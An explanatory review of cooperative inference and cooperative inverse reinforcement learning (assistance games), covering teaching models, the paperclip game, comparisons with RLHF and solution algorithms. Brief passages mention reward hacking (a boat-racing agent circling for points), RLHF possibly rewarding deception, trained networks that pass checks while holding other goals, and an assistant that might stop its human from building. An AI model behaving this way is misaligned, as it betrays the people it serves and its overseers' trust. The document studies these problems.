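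They compared one step with the full iteration on data from an earlier experiment, in which people bet on how many of three apples were red after hearing a statement about them. Both versions predicted that people would take "some" to mean "not all", so this result doesn't show how far people carry the reasoning. The two versions differ more on number words. If "two" literally means "at least two", the matrix has one positive diagonal, and the full iteration gives every number its exact meaning, which is closer to how people understand number words. One step reaches a cooperative index of only 0.5.

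### Optimal transport and partners who differ

Wang and colleagues also connected cooperative inference to optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here, the thing to be moved is probability. A plan P specifies how much probability each combination of data and hypothesis receives, with fixed totals for each row and column. The best plan minimises

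Σ C(d, h) × P(d, h) − (1/λ) × H(P)

For the teacher, the cost C(d, h) is −log P_L(h | d) plus the effort of showing d. It is low when d is easy to show and leads the learner to h. H(P) is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the plan is more spread out, and λ controls how strongly the agents favour low-cost combinations. Raising every entry of the starting matrix to the power λ and then applying Sinkhorn scaling gives the best plan. The two equations are the case λ = 1, and this result extends them to non-uniform priors.

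In the kitchen with mistakes, setting λ = 2 changes the 1/16 to 1/256. The entries on the main diagonal of the limit rise from 0.8 to 0.94, so both ingredients become better signals. As λ grows without bound, the plan concentrates on the diagonals with the largest product. If there is only one such diagonal, each hypothesis ends up with its own signal.

This precision becomes a drawback when the partners start from slightly different matrices. If the person thinks that bread suggests a sandwich slightly more than soup, and the helper thinks the reverse, a very large λ will turn this small difference into opposite codes. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that communication between mismatched partners got worse as λ increased.

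They proved that, at a fixed λ, the plan changes continuously with the matrix and both priors, so the partners' plans get closer as their assumptions do. If all entries and priors are positive, the plan also changes smoothly with them, so partners who discover a difference in their assumptions can approximately correct their plans without recomputing them from scratch. In simulations with random errors, the full iteration was more robust than the one-step version.

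But continuity doesn't guarantee that small errors have small effects. If one partner treats a mistaken tomato as impossible and the other gives it a weight of 1/100, the first partner's limit has 1 on the main diagonal and the second's has 0.91.

### Teaching over several rounds

Teachers usually show one example at a time and adapt to what the learner has understood. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) extends the model to this case. Before each example, both partners rescale the shared matrix so that every row adds up to 1 and the column totals are proportional to the learner's current beliefs. The teacher draws an example from the column for the true hypothesis, and the row for that example gives the learner's new beliefs. The teacher can make the same calculation, so it always knows what the learner believes.

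They proved that the learner's belief converges to the truth if the learner's prior doesn't rule it out, the teacher knows that prior, and both partners use the same matrix with no zeros. Ordinary Bayesian learning also converges, but usually more slowly. In simulations with random square matrices larger than 17 × 17, the cooperative method had a faster long-run convergence rate, averaged over hypotheses, in all 100 million samples of each size. With 20 × 20 matrices, it also gave better and less variable results after five examples.

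Cooperative inference relies on the teacher knowing the learner's prior. An ordinary Bayesian learner eventually overcomes a poor prior, provided that the prior gives the truth some probability. But a cooperative learner interprets each example as chosen for someone with particular beliefs, so if the teacher has misjudged those beliefs, the learner can become certain of the wrong hypothesis.

Simulations with three and four hypotheses suggested a limit on this risk. If the learner's prior is within a distance ε of the prior the teacher assumes, the learner should succeed with probability greater than 1 − ε/p, where p is the prior probability the teacher assumes the learner gives the true hypothesis. With p = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, the chance of success would be above 96%. Wang, Wang and Shafto state this bound as a conjecture without proof, unlike the continuity of a single round's plan, which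 is proved. When the partners' matrices differed instead of their priors, the success rate fell slowly for some kinds of error and rapidly for others.

### Experiments with people

Shafto and colleagues tested whether people choose and interpret examples this way. In their rectangle game, 73 students either saw a rectangle on a board or had to infer it. Teachers marked points, and the computer labelled each one as inside or outside the rectangle. The model predicts that teachers will put two inside points in opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge.

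Students who believed that a teacher had picked two points inside the rectangle drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. The model's predictions were less accurate when one point was inside and the other outside. In that case, students who had already acted as teachers put the inside point near a corner, but those who had only learned tended to do the opposite. No student had a real partner, so the experiment tested people's expectations about teaching rather than an exchange between two people.

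A second experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of learners' beliefs about how they were chosen. The researchers gave 28 people 27 cards with lines of different lengths and asked them to choose three that would teach someone else the range. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, as the model predicts, whereas random draws would most often produce three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged whether further lines belonged to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen, and others saw random ones. The researchers told half of each group that the cards came from a teacher and the other half that they were random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lines.

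Learning this way can also discourage exploration. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. In one condition, an adult said she would show the child how the toy worked, then demonstrated the squeak. These children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. The average was 1.2 when the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident and 1.15 when she demonstrated nothing.

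The two equations explain this result. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, so their absence from the demonstration is evidence that they don't exist. In a fourth condition, the adult gave the same demonstration but then said she had to leave. The absence of other functions was then uninformative, and the children found an average of 1.3 of them. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, a later study with a similar toy, found that instruction limited what children discovered only if it came with a demonstration. This fits the model, in which the inference depends on what the teacher chose to show.

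### Language models that know different things

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) required language models to combine private information to build a structure from large Lego blocks. Three models, called directors, each saw a different side view of the structure. A fourth model, the builder, saw none of these views and had to build the structure from the directors' instructions within 20 turns. Many games started with the structure partly built, so the results below are changes in the percentage completed.

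A builder working alone with access to all three views gained 62 to 64 percentage points, though at every turn it also received a list of three legal moves based on the goal. When directors gave the instructions and everyone could see all the views, teams gained only 10 to 16 points. With private views and a GPT-4.1-mini builder, teams gained 5.8 or 7.9 points, depending on the directors. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in giving and following instructions, even when nobody had private information.

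When GPT-4.1-mini also played the directors, asking the builder to consider whether each message was true, relevant, clear and informative enough raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points. The same prompt made no significant difference when GPT-5.4-mini played the directors. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model's messages already worked for a listener who took them literally. A tool that let the builder compare the likely effects of different instructions helped with every prompt. Without this tool, the prompt to reason about the directors' messages did not help GPT-4.1-mini.

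The researchers also compared messages that violated Grice's principles in different ways. False descriptions did the most damage, followed by irrelevant instructions and then excessive length. Giving two instructions at once, which made a message ambiguous, had almost no effect. Their explanation is that a capable listener can often recover the meaning of an unclear message, but a false or irrelevant one contains no useful instruction to recover. The main tests used only small models, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

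In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Battleship in which a captain looks for hidden ships and a spotter can see them. The captain can shoot or ask the spotter a yes-or-no question. In games between 42 people, spotters answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. On the same questions, 15 language models scored between 52.5% and 92.8%. Unlike people, the models did much worse when a question depended on earlier moves or conversation, for example to work out what "it" referred to.

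Explicit Bayesian inference improved the captains. The program sampled possible boards, calculated how much each candidate question would reduce uncertainty, and chose the question that would reduce it most. It also used the sampled boards to choose shots and decide when to stop asking. These additions raised Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people from 8% to 82%. The learner chooses what to ask here, unlike in cooperative inference, where the teacher chooses what to show. In both experiments, models that could write fluently still benefited from a separate procedure for working out what a message implied.

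### What the theory takes for granted

Cooperative inference needs a list of hypotheses in advance. The rules of the rectangle game supply this list, but *Sampling assumptions* points out that most real teaching doesn't provide such a clear one. The list must also be finite and is usually small. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that Sinkhorn scaling becomes infeasible when a learner has to find continuous parameters, such as the weights of a neural network.

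Their alternative limits the depth of the reasoning. From each random batch of examples, the teacher picks the one that should bring an ordinary learner closest to the target. The learner updates its parameters to fit that example and also favours values that would explain why the teacher chose it over the rest of the batch. Yuan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this learner improves faster than one that ignores the teacher's choice, even though the teacher wrongly assumes it is teaching an ordinary learner.

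The partners must also have common knowledge of the starting matrix. Each has to know what every signal literally suggests, know that the other knows it, and so on. The results on small differences relax this requirement but don't explain how two strangers would come to have nearly identical matrices.

The theory also ignores most of the effects of actions. It can penalise some examples more than others, but it doesn't model how actions change the world, and the learner only forms a belief. Wang, Wang and Shafto apply it to a teacher who walks across a grid to show which of two upper corners is the goal. From the middle of the bottom row, going left and going up are equally good ways to reach the left corner. The cooperative teacher prefers left because it is also evidence against the right corner. But if each further step from the goal reduces its value by 10%, their formula has the teacher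 go left with probability 0.37, up with probability 0.33 and right, away from the goal, with probability 0.30. A person who had to make the journey would have little reason to go right. In the kitchen example, a tomato is both a signal and an ingredient, so whether it is worth using as a signal depends on how it affects the meal and what the helper does next.

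## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and why it was proposed

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) accounts for both what a partner can learn from an action and how the action affects the task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of building a machine whose actions serve the values of the people around it. In their model a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

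### The case against a fixed objective

People often misstate what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a real case from a boat-racing video game. The designers used the game's score as the reward, and instead of winning the race, the agent went in circles in the wrong direction, collecting an item that raised the score.

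Better learning algorithms don't fix this kind of failure, because the machine already does well on the objective it has. Hadfield-Menell expects better algorithms to make the failure worse, because people will use more capable systems where mistakes do more harm, and because such systems are better at finding gaps between the stated and intended objectives. The thesis also gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses. This happens because the things the objective leaves out share resources with the things it includes.

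Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a running machine need to be sure they gave it the right purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should not give the machine a specific purpose, but should have it learn the right one as it goes along. They aim for machines that provably converge on the right purpose, but their 2016 paper contains no proof of this.

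### Two flaws in plain IRL

A machine could try to do this by using IRL to infer a reward function and then maximising it, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this plan.

One flaw is that the machine would adopt the person's wants as its own. A robot that infers from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee should not want coffee itself. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that learns from someone's morning routine and then washes its own face. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person washes their face. This flaw is easy to repair by giving the machine the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, so that learning changes only its estimate of what that reward is.

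Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, thinks developers have since repeated the mistake with language models. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he argues that a system trained to imitate people who pursue goals will probably acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself. His example is chatbots that try to persuade people to marry them. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot may produce such a conversation just by continuing a familiar kind of story.

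The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as they would if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate. A good teacher would explain the steps and point these things out. A good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup and accept that the first one may be undrinkable. Standard IRL has no way to represent this kind of teaching, questioning or practice.

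Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that this applies to language too. A machine that treats speech only as behaviour to be explained by IRL can learn how someone would like it to talk, but not what they are asking for, because a request makes sense only if the speaker expects it to change what the listener does.

These arguments support a model in which the machine is uncertain about its objective and the person can respond to the machine. To keep the model simple, CIRL also assumes that the person knows exactly what they want and that a single unchanging reward function describes it, but the arguments don't show that either assumption is true.

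### The definition

A CIRL game, or assistance game, is a two-player Markov game with a common payoff. The players are a human, H, and an assistant, R, which the original paper calls the robot. The game consists of:

- a set of world states s
- a set of actions aᴴ for the human and a set of actions aᴿ for the assistant
- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state
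- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ
- a reward function r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the reward parameters
- a discount factor γ

The game begins with s₀ and θ drawn from P₀, which both players know. At every step, both see the current state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed. Both players' policies can therefore depend on the history of states and actions, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected discounted return.

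Both players receive the reward at each step, but the assistant's policy does not take past rewards as an input. The reward measures how well the assistant has done. If the assistant could observe the reward after each step, it could use those rewards to work out θ and would have much less need to learn from the person.

In the kitchen, θ is the recipe. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that for a programming task, θ could be a set of tests the finished code has to pass. Since θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't, the assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ, and finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP.

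In a CIRL game, the human teaches and the assistant learns when doing so raises their shared reward; the definition requires neither. Cooperative inference instead measures success by the learner's belief. A fact about θ is useless to a CIRL assistant if it would never change the assistant's actions. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of an assistant that can only design computer chips. It would learn what the person wants from a chip and ignore their other preferences, without being told that the task was narrow.

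Hadfield-Menell treats CIRL as the simplest kind of assistance game, while more recent work such as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses the two terms interchangeably.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to show that a person can have a better option than demonstrating the task well. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The shared reward is the total value of everything they make.

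The assistant will learn nothing more once its turn comes, so it should choose the move that is best for the average θ under its belief. This extends a result that Ramachandran and Amir proved for IRL.

Suppose the person is an expert demonstrator, the paper's term for someone who makes whatever is worth most on their own move and ignores the effect on the assistant. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The expected values are then 67.5 for 90 staples, 50 for 50 of each and 22.5 for 90 paperclips, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of either item would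 be worth 45.

A person who knows that the assistant will respond this way is really choosing between three totals:

| Person makes | Assistant makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, two staples made by the person are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 immediately, but the assistant then produces a value of 50 instead of 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, so the person and assistant together gain 4.08 overall.

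The person should switch from two staples to one of each at the point where the totals are equal:

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 1 − 51/92 = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By the same reasoning, they should switch to two paperclips when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Anyone whose θ lies between the two switching points should make one of each, whereas an expert demonstrator would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

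The assistant has no reason to change its responses once it realises the person is teaching. If the person makes one of each, θ is now between 41/92 and 51/92, and its average is still 0.5. If the person makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92, which lowers the average to about 0.22 and makes 90 staples an even better choice. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

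The example proves a theorem about apprenticeship games, in which the assistant first learns from the human and then acts alone. Write πᴱ for the expert demonstrator's policy and br(π) for the other player's best response to π. There are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

If an assistant plays its best response to expert demonstrations, the person can therefore have a reason to stop providing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption IRL relies on.

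The theorem says only that such games exist. How much teaching helps depends on the game, and here one can calculate it by averaging the total reward over all values of θ:

| What the assistant learns from | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.50 |
| An expert demonstration | 69.00 |
| A demonstration chosen to teach | 69.27 |
| Being told θ | 69.28 |

Ordinary demonstration already provides nearly all of the benefit, and teaching captures almost all of the rest. Teaching changes what the person does for only 11% of the possible values of θ and never adds more than 5 to the total. The case for CIRL over IRL therefore depends on tasks in which an efficient demonstration leaves the assistant with more to learn.

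### Teaching a simulated robot

The experiment in the 2016 paper used a task of this kind. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot's learning program observed. The program then steered the robot from a random starting point. The reward at each square depended on how close it was to several fixed locations, and θ gave the weight of each location, from −1 to 1. The simulated human had access to both the locations and the weights, and the program had access only to the locations.

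The robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole routes. An expert demonstrator simply took the route with the highest reward. A teaching demonstrator chose the route τ that maximised

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is a list giving, for each location, the route's closeness to it summed over every step, so θ·φ(τ) is the route's reward. The list φ_θ is what the robot would expect on average from someone with reward parameters θ. The second term penalises routes whose lists differ from this average, and η sets the size of the penalty. The teacher can use only one route to convey what a distribution of routes would look like.

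In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is but little else. The teacher visits both areas with high rewards, so the robot's estimate of the rewards is much more accurate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on 500 random settings of θ, with either 3 or 10 weights. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. Teaching led to significantly lower regret and more accurate estimates in both cases. Its advantage on the two measures of accuracy was greater with 3 weights, which suggests that it is hard to convey many preferences with a single route.

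The result also depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate values of β. With β = 0, the robot learned nothing, as in the kitchen. With a very high β, it expected a perfect route, but many different rewards have the same perfect route, so the human could not show the robot which one was right.

No people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching would help this robot, but not that users would teach it this way. The simulated teacher knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot used, and the experimenters tuned η in advance. Regret was measured only over the second half of the game, so the comparison leaves out whatever reward the teacher gave up during the demonstration. The best evidence that people choose informative examples comes from experiments like the rectangle game of Shafto and colleagues, in which the teacher's choices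 affected only what the learner would infer.

### Related models of help

Two years before CIRL, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an assistant that helps someone whose goal it cannot see. The paper's hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP in which the person's goal is part of the hidden state and the person's actions are observations. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both this paper and the CIRL paper with introducing assistance games.

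Fern and colleagues treat the person's policy as part of the environment, as in the kitchen example where the person cooks without considering the helper. Such an assistant can infer the person's goal and act on it, but the model cannot explain why the person would change their behaviour to teach the assistant. In CIRL, the person is a second decision-maker. Hadfield-Menell adds the practical reason that an assistant's value depends heavily on how the person behaves. A designer may be able to make that behaviour more informative, for instance through a better interface, but a model with a fixed human policy cannot represent this change.

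Economists study a similar situation as the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, designs incentives to get an agent, such as an employee, to act in the principal's interest. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" collects cases in which the incentives backfire. For example, a university that rewards students for grades in the hope that they will learn also gives them a reason to cheat.

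The employee, however, has interests of their own, and would have them even if the employer could describe the job perfectly. In CIRL, the assistant wants only what the human wants, so any misalignment comes from not knowing what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this is the right model for AI, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This is a strong assumption, because if developers train a neural network and cannot choose its goals directly, the network may end up with interests that differ from the reward, which would put it in a position closer to the employee's.

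*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) contrasts CIRL with learning a reward function first and optimising it afterwards. A two-stage system has to finish learning before it acts. If it is still uncertain then, the best it can do is maximise the average reward across the remaining possible reward functions, which amounts to having a fixed objective again. Uncertainty about the objective changes behaviour only if the machine might still learn more.

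An assistant that learns and acts at the same time can take into account what it expects to learn later when it plans. The kitchen helper, for instance, can fetch the meat before it knows the recipe, whereas a two-stage helper would have to work out the recipe first. Designers could let the two-stage helper alternate between learning and acting, but it would still choose each action without considering what it might learn later.

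The assistant's own behaviour can also make the person's reward easier to infer. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a game in which the learner commits to a policy and its partner, who may be suboptimal, responds to it. The paper shows that the learner can identify the shared reward efficiently if its choice of policy has a large enough effect on how the world changes. Seeing how the partner responds to different circumstances can resolve ambiguity in IRL that remains after more observations of the same behaviour.

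### Training from human feedback

Most general-purpose AI assistants instead learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that score well under a reward function fitted to people's judgements. The people giving feedback do not take part in the task, whereas in an assistance game the person acts in the same environment as the assistant.

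Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can reward deception, because people can mistakenly approve of an unhelpful response. They add that if people rate one response at a time, a confident guess may score better than a clarifying question. Autocomplete tools for programmers have a related weakness, because they predict what the user would type next even when doing a different part of the job might be more useful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true θ, so the assistant gains nothing by merely appearing helpful. It also has a reason to ask a question whenever the answer would improve its later actions enough to outweigh the delay.

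The argument about deception depends on how accurately the reward used in training reflects what the user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. The program picked each house from a data set, so it could check every block against the correct plan. Developers have no such plan for what a real user wants from a conversation. They would have to train the assistant with simulated users whose goals they had written themselves, and how well it served real users would depend on how closely the simulated ones resembled them. Laidlaw and colleagues name the need for an accurate model of the human as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games.

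The objection about clarifying questions applies to rating single responses. Developers can also ask people to rate whole conversations, and a good question can then lead to a higher rating by improving the final answer. The remaining difference is that an RLHF-trained model need not represent its uncertainty about the user's goal, whereas an assistance game makes that uncertainty part of the problem the assistant has to solve. In 2024 Russell said that assistance games were still some distance from replacing products like ChatGPT.

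### Russell's three principles

Russell made the wider case for this approach in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. AI researchers, he argues, have defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He would rather judge machines by whether their actions achieve ours. He proposes three principles for designing them, and a summary of the book by Rohin Shah matches each one to a part of CIRL:

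1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. In CIRL, the assistant's reward is the human's reward.
2. The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are. In CIRL, only the human sees θ, and the assistant has to maintain a belief about it.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. In CIRL, the assistant learns from the human's actions, assuming that the human chose them to earn the most reward while knowing that the assistant doesn't know θ.

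Russell also expects a machine built on these principles to ask for guidance and let people switch it off. Researchers have examined this claim with a separate game.

Shah agrees with the change of goal but doubts that it is enough. The third principle requires a model of how preferences produce behaviour, which would be extremely hard to get completely right. Most of what people do is a small step in a larger plan, and they never consider most of the alternatives. For example, someone summarising a book has not just considered and rejected becoming a firefighter. Shah thinks people might be able to correct errors in the model as they appear, because an uncertain machine would let them, but he isn't sure this would be enough.

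His other doubt is that if developers build advanced AI by training large neural networks, a network may not end up pursuing the objective they chose. Training only checks the network's behaviour on the examples it sees. A network that keeps track of its uncertainty about what people want could pass the same checks as one that has merely learned to act that way in training. CIRL describes how an assistant should behave, but not how to make sure that a trained network reasons like such an assistant.

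Hadfield-Menell makes more modest claims for assistance games than Russell does. He told AXRP that they are primarily a tool for analysis, useful for finding out which information about people's goals a machine is missing. He did not think building the AI of 2021 as a solution to an assistance game would meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because the available methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough in a system capable of causing one.

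### What the human has to know

CIRL assumes that θ is constant and that the human knows it from the start. In an interview with AXRP, Hadfield-Menell discussed two interpretations of θ, neither of which satisfies both assumptions. If θ stands for what would be good for the person overall, it may well be constant, but the person probably doesn't know it and their behaviour may reveal little about it. If θ stands for what they feel like today, they probably do know it and act on it, but it will change.

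*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops the assumption that the person knows θ. A simulated person repeatedly chooses between options and learns how good they are only by trying them, like someone who has never drunk tea or coffee. An assistant with the correct model of how the person was learning improved results for most of the learning strategies tested. An assistant that modeled the person as a slightly noisy expert could lead to worse results than having no assistant, because it treated early experiments as settled preferences.

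The human also has to know how the assistant will respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding the best pair of policies only shows how well the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. It does not solve the game, because nobody can program the human to follow their half of the plan.

The paperclip game has a second equilibrium, in which the assistant takes two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. A person who knows this should use the reversed code too, because the assistant's 90 items matter far more than their own two. The pair then averages 68.3, about 1 less than with the natural code. But if the person uses the natural code and the assistant expects the reversed one, they average 24.8, less than half of what they would average if the assistant had learned nothing.

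In richer games the players could also use far more detailed codes. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that someone in a maze could ignore the maze and spell out their reward function in binary, moving left for 0 and right for 1. This could convey almost anything, but there is no limit to how badly the assistant might do if it uses a different code. Demonstrating the task conveys less, but it requires only that people tend to do what they want, and small mistakes in the demonstration usually lead to small errors in the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work the question of how two independent players arrive at matching policies. They suggested that the computed solutions might at least help train people to teach better.

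## Computing and learning solutions to assistance games

Even if the human and the assistant could agree on their policies before the game, someone would still have to find good ones. Finding them is easier in an assistance game than in a general Dec-POMDP, because only the human has private information.

### A coordinator in place of two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this by adapting a general technique for Dec-POMDPs, which introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. The right action for the person in the kitchen depends on a recipe that only the person knows, so the coordinator gives the person a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich and a tomato if you want soup". The helper has no private information, so the coordinator can give it an action directly, such as "fetch meat".

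The coordinator is a single agent that lacks some information, so its problem is a POMDP. In a general Dec-POMDP, it would have to allow for every history of private observations that each player might have had, and the number of these histories multiplies at every step. In an assistance game, it has to allow only for θ, which never changes. With two recipes, the coordinator's POMDP has just twice as many states as the kitchen.

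Since the coordinator chose the human's rule, it knows which recipes would have led to the action it sees. A belief about θ therefore captures everything useful in the past, and there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief. The human has seen the same events and can also calculate the belief, so the human can plan what to teach.

The reduction requires that only one player has private information and that both receive exactly the same reward. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) could not use it for the drone-racing coach in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, because the learner wants to fly well now, with help, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly alone. They instead built a model of the learner into the simulator, which left the coach as the only decision-maker.

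The coordinator still has far too many actions to choose from. A rule has to cover every possible θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules for the human, each of which can go with any of the assistant's |Aᴿ| actions. In the kitchen, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing:

| Possible recipes | Rules for the person | Actions for the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
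| 6 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

### Letting the human choose

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the game and compares plans for the helper. A plan σ consists of the helper's next action aᴿ and a further plan v for each action the person might take. Once the helper's plan is fixed, the person's best action is easy to find, because the person knows θ and can see where each action leads. Write α_σ(s, θ) for the return from plan σ in state s when the reward parameters are θ. The modified Bellman update is

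α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × α_v(s′, θ), summed over s′

where v is the plan that follows aᴴ. The algorithm takes the maximum separately for each θ. With two recipes, it compares the person's four actions once for each recipe instead of considering all 16 rules. It loses nothing by doing so, because the players share a reward, and the action that is best for the person is also best for the pair.

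The savings grow quickly with the length of the plan. With three recipes but only two ingredients, each player has three actions and the coordinator has 81. Since the person can respond in three ways, the coordinator has 81⁴, or about 43 million, possible two-step plans, while the helper alone has 3⁴ = 81.

In experiments with two ingredients, the standard algorithm took 4.4 seconds to solve the game with two recipes and 394.5 seconds with three. With four recipes, it used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory and failed. The modified algorithm took 0.11 seconds for three recipes and 0.31 for six. Adding ingredients slowed both methods. With three ingredients, the standard algorithm had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

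The same idea speeds up approximate methods, which sample possible futures instead of comparing every plan. It also works when the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the maximum in the update becomes an average over the person's actions, weighted by the probability of each action. The person still takes the helper's response into account when choosing.

In one solution, the person signals that they want a sandwich by waiting while the helper prepares meat, which both meals need. A person who wants soup prepares a tomato instead. Waiting would be a mistake for someone cooking alone, but here it doesn't delay the sandwich, because a sandwich takes three portions and two cooks can prepare four in two steps. Soup takes four portions, so waiting would delay it by a step. Preparing bread would be a less clear signal, because a person who wants soup might also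 start with it.

This pair made the right meal every time. When the person cooked as if alone and the helper interpreted their actions that way, the pair failed in up to half of the games. Malik and colleagues also tested helpers with different assumptions about the person in a game with four recipes. If the person signalled, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when the person made random errors. If the person ignored the helper, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time when the person made no errors and about 40% when they did. These people were all simulated, and a pilot study with real people gave only preliminary evidence that people signal in this way.

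Most assistance games still cannot be solved exactly in practice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a class of games in which one exchange is enough to determine the goal, but larger games generally need approximation.

### Helping to build a house

Earlier work on assistance games considered fewer than 20 possible goals, according to Laidlaw and colleagues. Their Minecraft game has about 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a human and an assistant build a house, but only the human sees the blueprint. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations and place or break blocks. Each correct change adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the blueprint, but it needs to know a lot to help with decoration.

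Malik's algorithm finds the human's and the assistant's policies together. Laidlaw and colleagues fix the human's policy, using a model of how people play, and look for the assistant's best response to it. As in the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, the human is part of the environment and doesn't work out how best to teach this particular assistant.

They first tried PPO, the policy-gradient method that had worked well for teams. It could easily build a house when it knew the plan. Without the plan, a version with memory built a net 0% of the house, and its simulated partner needed 203 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone. The reward was too noisy to learn from because it also depended on the human's actions, and even a sensible guess about the plan could turn out wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were mistakes, so it learned to do almost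 nothing.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, along with other adjustments, raised its share to 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so it could do the work itself.

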